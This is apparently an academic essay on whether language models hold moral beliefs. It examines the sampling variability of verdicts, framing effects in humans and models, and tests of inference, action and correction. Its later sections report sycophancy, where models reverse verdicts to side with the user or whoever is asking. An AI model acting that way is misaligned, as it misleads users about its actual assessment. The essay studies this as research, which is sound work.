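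Moral relativists, who think moral claims are true only relative to a standard, might reject premise 4. But if the standard belongs to a culture or the user, it stays the same from one draw to the next, so the two verdicts still conflict. To make both true, a relativist would have to let each answer set its own standard. The model could then never make a moral mistake.

It is harder to answer someone who thinks there is no fact about whether the lie is permissible. The two verdicts still cannot both be true, but perhaps neither is false, so that sampling the opposite verdict would not produce a false belief. The argument has to assume that the question has an answer. Without that assumption, a critic can still object that the model gives a definite verdict when none is correct.

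### The least number of false verdicts

Premise 4 also implies a minimum error rate, even if the model has no beliefs. Suppose a share f of the verdicts on a question are "permissible" and the rest are "wrong". Then a share 1 − f of the verdicts are false if the act is permissible, and a share f are false if it is wrong. So at least the smaller share, min(f, 1 − f), must be false.

For the lie, f is 0.88 under phrasing A and 0.27 under phrasing B, so at least 12 percent of the answers to A and at least 27 percent of the answers to B are false. These minimums add up to 39 false answers in 200. If both phrasings express the same question, they cannot both be reached, because the minimum for A requires the lie to be permissible and the minimum for B requires it to be wrong.

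| The truth about the lie | False answers to A | False answers to B | Total in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissible | 12 | 73 | 85 |
| Wrong | 88 | 27 | 115 |

The minimum of 85 applies only if every answer affirms or denies the same proposition, and that proposition is either true or false. If "wrong" in phrasing B means only that the lie wrongs the friend in some respect, the pooled figure does not apply.

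When there are more than two possible verdicts and only one can be correct, the share of false verdicts is at least 1 minus the share of the most common verdict. On the Reddit posts, the models' three answers disagreed 8.3 percent of the time. If exactly one of the five possible verdicts is correct for each quarrel, at least one of the three answers was false in each of these cases, so at least 2.8 percent of all the answers on these posts were false. This minimum can be calculated without knowing who was at fault in any of the quarrels.

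The true rate of error could be far higher, because the calculation cannot detect a mistake that a model always makes. If a model answers "permissible" 100 times out of 100, as few as 0 or as many as 100 of its answers could be false. Clarke-Doane and Baras describe a computer that is supposed to identify prime numbers but is stuck on the answer "prime". The last ten numbers that its user, Jan, entered all happened to be prime. The computer's answers were consistent and true, but Jan's beliefs were unsafe, because he could easily have entered a number that wasn't prime. A model that always answers "permissible" would be equally consistent, and its answers would be true as long as people asked it only about permissible acts.

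### Choosing the method

Whether a belief is safe depends on how broadly one describes the method that produced it. Clarke-Doane and Baras concede that any true belief is safe under some description of its method and unsafe under another. For example, Russell's stopped clock is perfectly reliable if the method is "looking at this clock at noon".

Suppose the method is "asking phrasing A at a temperature near zero". Every draw then gives the answer "permissible", but phrasing B always produces "wrong". If someone asks each phrasing 100 times, exactly 100 of the 200 answers are false, compared with at least 85 at temperature 1. The minimum is lower at temperature 1 because the model sometimes gives the true answer to the phrasing it usually answers falsely.

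An engineer could also keep temperature 1 and use the same seed every time. The model would then repeat one draw, and if that draw was one of the 12, it would always call the lie wrong. Clarke-Doane and Baras discuss a similar case. Aya learns which numbers are prime from a computer that would give the same correct answers in every possible world, and then gets evidence that the computer has been using a random number generator. They suggest that her beliefs seem unjustified because we think of her method as trusting a random number generator, which usually leads to false beliefs. Fixing the seed similarly makes a model's answers repeatable without giving it a better reason for any of them.

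Voting is a better way to remove chance. If a program asks the model phrasing A 101 times and reports the majority verdict, the probability that "wrong" wins is less than one in a billion billion. Under phrasing B, the probability that "permissible" wins is less than one in two million. Voting works less well when the model is nearly evenly split. If it answers "permissible" 52 percent of the time, "wrong" will still win about a third of the 101-draw votes.

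Voting also doesn't settle the conflict between the phrasings. "Permissible" gets 57.5 percent of the answers and tends to win when A and B are used equally often, but it gets about 47 percent and tends to lose when B is used twice as often as A. Whoever runs the vote would need a reason to prefer one mixture of wordings, and drawing more answers doesn't provide one.

Someone who adopts the majority verdict forms her belief by polling the model. Her belief could be safe, in the sense that the poll could not easily have gone the other way, even though the belief of each instance she polled was unsafe. A user who asks only once forms her belief by asking the model and trusting its reply, and this method may or may not include the choice of wording. In another case from *Global Safety*, Tom takes his temperature with a thermometer picked at random from a box, and the reading is right because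 he happened to pick the only one that works. His belief seems unsafe, because he could easily have picked another. A user who types phrasing A is in a similar position if she could just as naturally have typed B. This doesn't apply to a company whose software always sends phrasing A, because the software could not easily have sent B.

### When a contrary draw is very rare

A contrary verdict that appears in 12 draws of 100 could easily have happened, in any ordinary sense of "easily". It is less clear whether this is true of one that appears once in 10,000. Sampling at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary gives every token some chance, so even a model that names Paris as the capital of France could conceivably name London. If every possible draw counted as one that could easily have happened, no sampled answer would be safe, and safety would not distinguish the model's answer about a contested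 lie from its answer about a textbook fact.

Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio describe the same problem for ordinary knowledge in *Knowledge and Objective Chance*. According to quantum physics, a falling marble has a tiny chance of passing through the floor. If every outcome with some chance of happening is a close possibility, nobody knows that a dropped marble will land on the floor. Philosophers who accept the safety condition and want to avoid this result have to say that some possible outcomes are not close.

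They might set a threshold and ignore risks below it, but Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, denies that safety is a matter of probability. If a person is safe from being shot by X, by Y, by Z and by anyone else, she is safe from being shot. This would be bad reasoning if "safe" meant only that the risk was small, because small risks add up. Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2019), in *Varieties of Risk*, contrast the standard view that a risk depends on how probable the outcome is with Pritchard's view that it depends on how close the outcome is.

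Pritchard supports his view with lotteries. Long odds alone don't let a ticket holder know that her ticket will lose, but she can know that it lost by reading the result in a newspaper, even if a misprint is more likely than a win. He argues that less would have to change for her to win than for the newspaper to misprint the result. A few balls would have to fall differently, while a misprint would have to get past several checks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a single technical glitch could also cause a misprint, so the comparison is not obviously right.

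On Pritchard's explanation, even a very rare contrary draw looks like a close possibility, because only one pseudo-random number has to be different. Taking the majority of 101 draws makes a contrary result more distant as well as less probable, because under phrasing A at least 51 separate draws would each have to go against the model's strong tendency. The encyclopedia gives a similar example of a distant possibility, in which sixty golfers all score a hole-in-one on the same hole.

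Williamson excludes rare outcomes differently. He thinks a case may not be close because something in it goes against a trend, even one that is not a strict law. One contrary draw in 10,000 might count as such an exception. Twelve in 100 seems too many, since saying "wrong" that often is part of the model's normal behaviour.

This answer is harder to accept when many people use the model. Suppose 100,000 people ask the model the same question, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the contrary verdict. The chance that at least one gets it is above 99.99 percent. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio think it natural to say that anything with a high chance of happening could easily happen. If so, there is a close world in which somebody gets the contrary verdict, and that person's belief is unsafe. But nothing distinguishes her from the other users, so none of their beliefs seem safe, although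 each would have seemed safe if only one person had asked.

No one has established how rare a contrary draw must be before it stops being a close possibility, and for very rare draws there may be no sharp answer. Very low rates are also hard to tell apart. By the 3/n rule, a researcher would need about 30,000 identical answers to be confident that the contrary rate was below 1 in 10,000. This uncertainty does not make the verdict on the lie safe, because contrary draws are common under both phrasings.

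### Unsafe belief, no belief and credence

An unsafe belief is still a belief, so a model cannot have an unsafe belief about the lie and also have no belief about it. If the model has no belief about the lie, premise 1 is false and there is no belief whose safety we could assess.

The two readings also rely on the same evidence. Contradictory answers support the claim that a model's belief is unsafe only if the model has a belief. On accounts that require beliefs to be stable, those answers are also evidence that it has none. As the model's answers approach an even split, it becomes more obvious that it could have answered otherwise and less plausible that it believes either answer.

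The argument for unsafe belief is therefore strongest when a model is consistent within each conversation but not across conversations. An instance that consistently applies the conclusion of its reasoning, and gives it up only for a good reason, has much of what we expect of a believer. Yet it could easily have reached the opposite conclusion. A model that answers immediately and contradicts itself two messages later gives much less support to premise 1.

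Credence is a third possibility, and the definitions of safety don't directly apply to it. A credence of 0.6 that the lie is permissible is neither true nor false, so it cannot be a false belief. Sarah Moss argues in *Epistemology Formalized* (2013) that credences can still be knowledge, and that probabilistic knowledge is safe just as ordinary knowledge is. To see what this might mean, suppose that a forecaster and her neighbour both think that rain is 60 percent likely. She has studied the data, so her credence could be knowledge. He has misremembered yesterday's forecast and could as easily have come up with 20 percent, so his credence is right only by luck.

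It is harder to say what would make a credence about the lie right. There can be a 60 percent chance of rain, but Clarke-Doane and Baras point out that a necessary moral truth presumably has an objective probability of 1. If the lie is permissible and all the relevant facts are in the prompt, a credence of 0.6 doesn't match that probability. It could still match how strongly the available arguments support the claim that the lie is permissible. The credence would then be safe if the model could not easily have formed a credence that the arguments don't support.

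If the model stated a probability close to 0.6 under both phrasings while its yes-or-no verdicts kept reversing, the reversals would not show that it had unsafe beliefs. Philosophers dispute whether the arguments support exactly one probability, but if they do, a model that stated a different probability under each phrasing would be wrong under at least one of them.

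## Inference, action and correction in people and models

People also give inconsistent answers to moral questions, and few observers conclude that they have no moral beliefs, so inconsistency alone can't show that a language model has none. But people draw conclusions from their moral judgments, act on them, remember them and sometimes correct them. If models do none of this, their inconsistency could be a sign that they have no moral beliefs, even if the same inconsistency in a person could just be a flaw in their beliefs.

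### People who answer twice

For *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, someone could save five people by doing something that would cause another person's death. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it". The researchers changed the characters' names between sessions to make participants less likely to remember the stories.

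Participants changed 49 percent of their ratings, by nearly two points on average. In 14 percent of cases they crossed the midpoint, reversing their judgment about whether the person should act. The reversal rate ranged from 8 percent for a transplant dilemma to 20 percent for another. More than half of the participants reversed at least one judgment across the six dilemmas, so a few erratic people can't account for the result.

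These changes could be harmless if people had thought again and found better reasons. To find out, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited the participants back for a third session and analyzed the answers of 241 of them. A change made for a reason should last, but people who had crossed the midpoint on a dilemma between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of crossing it again before the third. Only 19 percent of the first set of reversals came from participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about the dilemmas. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to reverse.

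Helzer and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017). They asked 122 adults to answer "yes" or "no" to five dilemmas in two sessions at least eight days apart. The correlation between people's average answers in the two sessions was 0.66, and they called the judgments highly consistent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also found a correlation of 0.66, but they calculated theirs by averaging the correlations for separate dilemmas. Helzer's averages can hide reversals, because someone who switches from "yes" to "no" on one dilemma and from "no" to "yes" on another keeps the same average.

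Both results are compatible with people having stable moral outlooks but unstable verdicts. A person may favour saving the larger number in most cases, both this week and next, and still change her mind about a particular case. Judgments about dilemmas also don't seem unusually unstable. Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* compared them with answers to two questionnaires about general moral statements and found similar stability on three measures.

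On this evidence, people are not clearly more consistent than models when the question stays the same. The four models in the Reddit study disagreed with themselves in roughly 6 percent of pairs of runs, while 14 percent of the human ratings crossed the midpoint. The comparison is rough, because the people faced harder cases and answered a week apart, while the models ran at a low temperature and had different answer options. Some of the human reversals may also be mistakes in using the scale. Still, a critic who denies that a model has a belief because it contradicts itself in one out of ten pairs of runs would have to say the same about many people.

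### Philosophers and the order of the questions

In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether training in ethics makes people's judgments less dependent on how a case is presented. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two versions of the trolley problem in random order. In one, a switch diverts a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. In the other, someone saves the five by pushing a man into the boxcar's path or dropping him there through a trapdoor.

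They also asked participants to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would kill 800 people. The first would save 200 for certain, and the second had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Another version described the same programmes by how many people would die. People usually prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths, although the expected number of deaths is the same for both options.

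Order and wording both substantially affected the philosophers' answers, and no less than they affected the other group's. Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, but this didn't reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these specific issues, or among participants who said they had already held a stable opinion.

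An earlier study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, from 2012, suggests that people can base principles on a verdict that the order of the questions helped to produce. Participants were more likely to judge the footbridge and switch cases alike when they saw the footbridge first. The order also affected whether philosophers later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Non-philosophers showed no such effect for that doctrine, but they did for a principle about actions and omissions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman call the evidence on principles tentative.

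The philosophers' endorsements followed from their verdicts, but those verdicts depended partly on an accident. A model that gives the answer "permissible" at random and then defends it is therefore more like a person than it first seems.

### Do framing effects make moral beliefs unreliable?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used such findings to attack moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without an argument for them. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument in five steps:

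1. If our moral intuitions form in circumstances where they are unreliable, and we ought to know this, we need independent support before they are justified.
2. Framing effects make the intuitions they influence unreliable.
3. Such effects influence our moral intuitions in a wide range of circumstances.
4. We ought to know this.
5. In those circumstances, therefore, our moral intuitions need independent support.

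Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise for the sake of argument but objects to the second. A frame that changes one verdict in a hundred leaves the other 99 unchanged. To show that intuitions are unreliable, Sinnott-Armstrong would need to show that a frame is likely enough to determine what someone believes, and that likelihood depends on the size of the effect.

Demaree-Cotton illustrates how to measure the effect of order with an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron about a man who lies to a buyer about a defect in his car. When participants read about a stranger first and a friend last, 88 percent rated the lie to the friend as worse. When the order was reversed, 66 percent did. Demaree-Cotton infers a 22 percent chance that the order determined a given participant's judgment. She applies this method to a range of studies and concludes that it is unclear whether they support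 Sinnott-Armstrong's argument.

Her method works only if everyone who would change their answer would change it in the same direction. The 22-point gap could come from 22 people in 100 changing one way and none the other, or from 34 changing one way and 12 the other, so the share of people who change could be anywhere from 22 to 46 percent. This is one reason to show each person both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of framing in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. Such a study also needs a noise floor, which is the rate at which people reverse their verdicts even when the wording stays the same.

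However, a belief determined by a frame can still be true, so the chance that a frame determines a belief differs from the chance that the belief is false. If the order reversed 22 percent of judgments about the car, only one judgment in each contradictory pair would be false. If both orders were equally common, order would account for errors in about 11 percent of judgments. Sinnott-Armstrong's own examples of unreliability have much higher error rates, of 45 or 50 percent.

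A meta-analysis also suggests that the typical effect is modest. McDonald and colleagues (2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, on whether describing a choice in positive or negative terms changes moral judgments. The average difference was 0.50 standard deviations, but only 0.22 after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If ratings follow a bell curve and verdicts are close to evenly split, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations would change the share of people giving a particular verdict by about 9 percentage points.

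The invented model does far worse. Its share of "permissible" answers differs by 61 points between the two phrasings, and at least 42.5 percent of its answers are false if both phrasings express the same question. Demaree-Cotton's defence of human intuitions would not work for this model's verdicts, but it might work for those of a real model whose verdicts change only a little more often after a trivial edit than when the question is repeated unchanged.

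Both sides of this dispute assume that participants have beliefs, and neither takes a framing effect to show that a participant believed nothing. Sinnott-Armstrong treats an intuition as a kind of belief and argues that it is unjustified. Demaree-Cotton argues about how often such beliefs are wrong. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) come closest to denying belief when they write that people whose judgments change arbitrarily seem to lack underlying moral values that guide them. But someone can make a moral judgment without a stable value guiding it.

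### Drawing conclusions from a verdict

People usually see some of what follows from their moral judgments. Someone who thinks a lie was wrong will tend to think that the liar had a reason to apologise, and that it was also wrong to pay him to lie. These connections make it easier to treat the person's judgment as a belief, even if she would have judged differently last week.

Researchers have tested models on verdicts much more than on such connections. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that they focused too much on whether verdicts were accurate and too little on the quality of the reasoning. Most of the papers used prepared scenarios that already pointed out the morally relevant features. A model can do well on those without showing that it would notice the same features when they aren't pointed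 out. Some newer benchmarks are meant to fill this gap. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), for example, evaluates how a model reasons as well as what it decides.

The RIET Lab built a small benchmark to test whether twelve frontier models could take a moral principle, identify what mattered in a situation, and reason step by step to a verdict. Many scores were low, but follow-up experiments suggested that much of the poor performance came from the required output format and the way the lab framed the task, not from an inability to reason. Huang similarly found that yes-or-no questions hid steadier judgments. A failed inference is therefore weak evidence against belief until the researcher has tried another format.

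Good moral language is also weak evidence for belief. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) used language models to classify more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classical dilemmas. The categories were the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to reasoning from general principles. The responses overwhelmingly fell into the highest, post-conventional stages. But a model can learn to write about rights and principles from texts that discuss them. To test whether it draws conclusions from a principle, a researcher has to change the principle and see whether the verdict changes to match.

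For the lie to the dying friend, she could ask some copies of the model whether the lie is permissible and then whether a nurse who helped to tell it did anything wrong, and ask other copies about the nurse first. Suppose the model says that the lie is permissible and the nurse blameless in 88 percent of conversations, and that the lie is wrong and the nurse blameworthy in the other 12 percent. It would draw the right conclusion from its first answer every time, even though its answers varied between conversations. If instead it excused the nurse in 88 percent of conversations whichever verdict it gave on the lie, the two answers would be independent, and they would be consistent in only 79 percent of conversations (0.88² + 0.12²).

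The model would reach that 79 percent without drawing any conclusions. A study that counts only how often answers fit together will overstate how much the model infers whenever one answer is much more common than the other. The better measure is how much the judgment of the nurse changes when the verdict on the lie changes.

### Acting and remembering

If a person says that a lie is permissible but refuses to tell it, and has no other reason to refuse, we have grounds to doubt what she said. Researchers can compare a model's stated view with its choice in a simulated task. Pal and colleagues did this with bets, and Smolin and Wilder with choices such as whether to screen a patient, but neither study concerned moral verdicts. On moral dilemmas, Huang found that what models said they would do usually matched their ratings of the options, but this doesn't show that they would act that way.

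A more direct test would let the model run a simulated email account. The dying friend emails the user to ask whether an old quarrel with his brother is settled, but the brother has refused to speak to him. The user asks the model to draft a comforting reply. A model that acts on its verdict should be willing to help if it called such lies permissible and should at least object if it called them wrong.

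The test should ask about a lie that the user tells, because developers may train a model never to deceive anyone itself. A model could consistently think that a friend may tell a merciful lie but an assistant may not. Its refusal to send a false message in its own name would then be weak evidence of what it thinks about the friend's lie. A refusal to help the user lie is better evidence, though the model might still refuse because of a general rule against drafting false statements.

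In their February 2026 preprint *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues looked for internal states that guide the answers of two models, Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B. They gave the models factual questions with a false suggestion in the prompt, such as a claim that the capital of France is New York. While a model reasoned, they repeatedly copied its internal state into a separate run of the model and recorded whether the resulting text mentioned Paris or New York. They measured how dominant each answer was by the share of states that produced its name.

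The difference between the two shares predicted which answer the model would give. Yalon and colleagues could steer the model to an answer in 67 to 85 percent of cases by slightly strengthening the state that corresponded to it. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows the internal state helps cause the answer. But they count the final answer as the action, so the result doesn't show that the same state would guide what the model writes in an email or how it bets. And they tested the model on resolving pronouns, not on moral questions.

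Their method would be hard to apply to the lie. They left out pairs in which one term can't be defined without the other, such as "car" and "Chevrolet", to keep the competing answers distinct. "Permissible" and "wrong" are such a pair. Both words would also appear often in reasoning about the lie, whatever the model concluded.

People and models differ more in what they remember. A person usually remembers having taken a position on lying, and others may hold her to it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite evidence that people see leaders who abandon a moral position as hypocritical and ineffective. So people have a social reason to stay consistent, and their consistency may come partly from remembering what they said. A model in a new conversation usually has no record of its earlier verdict, so resampling it is a little like retesting someone who has forgotten the earlier sessions.

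A person who forgot earlier sessions could still have moral beliefs. If she condemned cruelty in every session and objected whenever she saw it, the forgetting would hardly matter. But she could not notice when she had contradicted an earlier answer, so she would lose one of the usual ways of correcting a belief. A model with notes from earlier conversations could notice, but if it then repeated its old verdict, the researcher would have to find out whether it agreed with the notes or only copied them.

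### Changing a verdict for a reason

People sometimes revise a moral judgment when they meet a good counterargument or realise that the judgment conflicts with a principle they accept. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite studies of both, although few of the changes in their own study seem to have happened for either reason. Comparing cases can also change a judgment. *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies, with 719 participants in all, in which people judged cases of killing one person to save others. They thought it worse to kill someone directly to save many than to kill someone indirectly to save a few when they rated the cases separately, but less bad when they compared them side by side.

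That reversal need not be a fault. Seeing both cases together may draw attention to the number of lives saved, which is a good reason to judge them differently. So if a model changes its answer when a researcher asks two questions in one conversation, the change is not necessarily a sign of weak belief.

Models may also change a verdict to agree with the user, which is called sycophancy. Oh and Demberg connect it to training that encourages answers matching what users believe. When a model reverses its verdict after an objection, it could therefore be responding to a reason in the objection or just to the fact that the user objected. The follow-up questions in *TrolleyBench* don't distinguish between these causes.

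A researcher could separate the effect of pressure from the effect of a reason by copying a conversation in which the model has called the lie permissible. In one set of copies, the user only says "I think you're wrong." In another, the user adds that the friend once made everyone promise never to lie to him about his illness. If the model reversed in 40 of 100 copies after the bare objection and in 70 of 100 after the objection with the promise, the promise would account for at most 30 of the 70 reversals. The researcher should also test mentioning the promise neutrally, without any objection, and repeat the experiment on conversations in which the model first called the lie wrong. A model that gives way to pressure will tend to reverse in those conversations too, but the promise should make a reversal less likely.

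Many philosophers think we should trust our judgments less when equally competent people disagree with us. This would justify lowering confidence, but not firmly stating the opposite view. It should also matter who disagrees and how much they know. A model that reverses just as readily for an anonymous stranger as for an experienced hospice chaplain is not treating the disagreement as evidence.

Yalon and colleagues included a contrast of this kind in their experiments on facts. In some prompts, the false claim came from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and in others from an anonymous Reddit post. Other prompts told the model to treat the user's word as absolutely authoritative, or to trust its own knowledge. These changes systematically affected how dominant each answer was inside the model. A reliable source is a reason to believe a claim, whereas an instruction to defer is only a reason to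 repeat it. If both changed the internal state in the same way, researchers could not use the method to tell whether a model had changed its mind or was only following the instruction.

Disputes raise a similar problem. Suppose the man who lied to his dying friend asks a model whether he did wrong, and the friend's daughter asks another copy the same question. If the model's answer favors him when he asks and goes against him when she does, the model may be siding with whoever is asking. The answers may also differ because he described his friend's fear and she described her father's hatred of being deceived. The fair test is to give both copies the same complete account and change only who is asking.

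Siding with the user doesn't explain everything models do in such disputes. In the Reddit study, a narrator who ended his post by insisting he had done nothing wrong sometimes got more blame, as happened with the man with the anxious girlfriend. A model could have a good reason to react this way, since defensiveness may be a sign of guilt. It could also have learned that in stories on the forum, people who protest their innocence usually turn out to be at fault.

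### Imitation and moral competence

That last possibility is an instance of what Haas and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) call the facsimile problem. A model may give appropriate moral answers by imitating moral reasoning, without responding to what makes those answers appropriate. The team included researchers at Google DeepMind and the philosopher Joshua May. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of May's university, the team distinguishes moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations.

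Standard tests can't distinguish moral reasoning from reliance on familiar patterns, because a model has probably seen the questions, the usual answers and much of the commentary during training. Haas and colleagues therefore propose adversarial tests, which use new cases designed to mislead a model that relies on familiar patterns. One example is a case of artificial insemination that makes a father the half-brother of his own child. A model that reacted to the strange family relationship might condemn the arrangement as incest, even though it doesn't require anyone to have sex with a relative.

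They also propose changing one feature of a case at a time, including some that matter morally and some that don't. Deceiving a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when it is part of a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no moral difference. Both kinds of change are necessary because a model that calls every lie permissible will correctly ignore the day but miss the difference between a surprise party and an affair. Researchers should also repeat each case with different wording and formats, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

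In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) found that models did better than people without training in ethics on standard moral vignettes, but several did worse on new cases that included irrelevant detail. The writer of a standard vignette has already selected what matters, and the models may have depended on that selection. The models date from 2025 at the latest, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

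May doesn't think that current AI systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes the best models as probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. As evidence, it recommends asking a really capable model, with reasoning switched on, about any moral problem. This would correct an impression based on weak models, but a model that only imitated moral competence could also pass the test, since readers would be judging how good the answers look.

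The facsimile problem is easy to overstate, because people also learn their moral views from others. A child may condemn lying at first only because her parents do. If she later objects to a new kind of deception, and excuses a surprise party without being told to, it no longer matters that she began by copying. Learning an answer from human texts doesn't rule out belief in a model either. The test is whether the model's answers now depend on the relevant features of cases it has never seen.

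Someone can also have a moral belief without moral competence. A fanatic may firmly believe that all lies are wrong and ignore every consideration against it. He would do badly on a test of moral competence, but he would still have a moral belief. Failing an adversarial test is therefore better evidence that a model's verdicts are unreliable than that it has no moral beliefs. Failure counts against belief mainly when the verdicts depend on features unrelated to the act being judged, such as the format of the question.

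### Training a model to be consistent

A developer could try to train away the inconsistency by giving the model many pairs of equivalent questions, such as "Is it permissible to lie?" and "Would it be wrong to lie?", and rewarding it whenever its two answers agree. After enough training, the model might give the same verdict on the lie nearly every time it was asked, under every phrasing, and so pass the tests of repetition and rewording that it used to fail.

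Consistency training can turn a slight, accidental lean in the starting model into a firm verdict, because the reward doesn't depend on which verdict the model settles on. The invented model leans slightly towards "permissible", so training would probably strengthen that lean. A similar model that leaned slightly the other way would probably end up calling the lie wrong every time. Both would earn the full reward, but if the question has a true answer, at least one of them would always be mistaken.

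The verdict could still be a belief, since people also form firm beliefs by accident. Training may have taught the model to treat the lie as permissible wherever the matter arises. Or it may have taught the model only to recognise questions of this form and give matching answers, as a pupil can memorise an exam answer without being able to use it.

A researcher could tell these apart by testing behaviour that the developer never rewarded. If the developer trained the model only on yes-or-no verdicts, the researcher could check whether it also excuses the nurse who helped, drafts the comforting email, and stops demanding an apology from the liar. If all of these change together, the training has produced much of the pattern that Schwitzgebel requires for a belief*. If only the yes-or-no answers change, the training has corrected those answers without producing that pattern. The researcher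 would have to run the same tests before training too, because the model may already have treated the lie as permissible in its emails and only answered direct questions badly.

Training on agreement alone could also make a model too rigid. The easiest way to give matching answers is to ignore the details of the case, so the model might still call the lie permissible after learning that the friend had made everyone promise not to lie to him. To prevent this, the developer would need to include pairs in which the answer should change, and someone would have to decide which pairs those are. The developer also has to decide which objections should change the model's verdict. If she rewards the model for keeping its verdict whenever a user disagrees, it will resist pressure but may also learn to resist good arguments.
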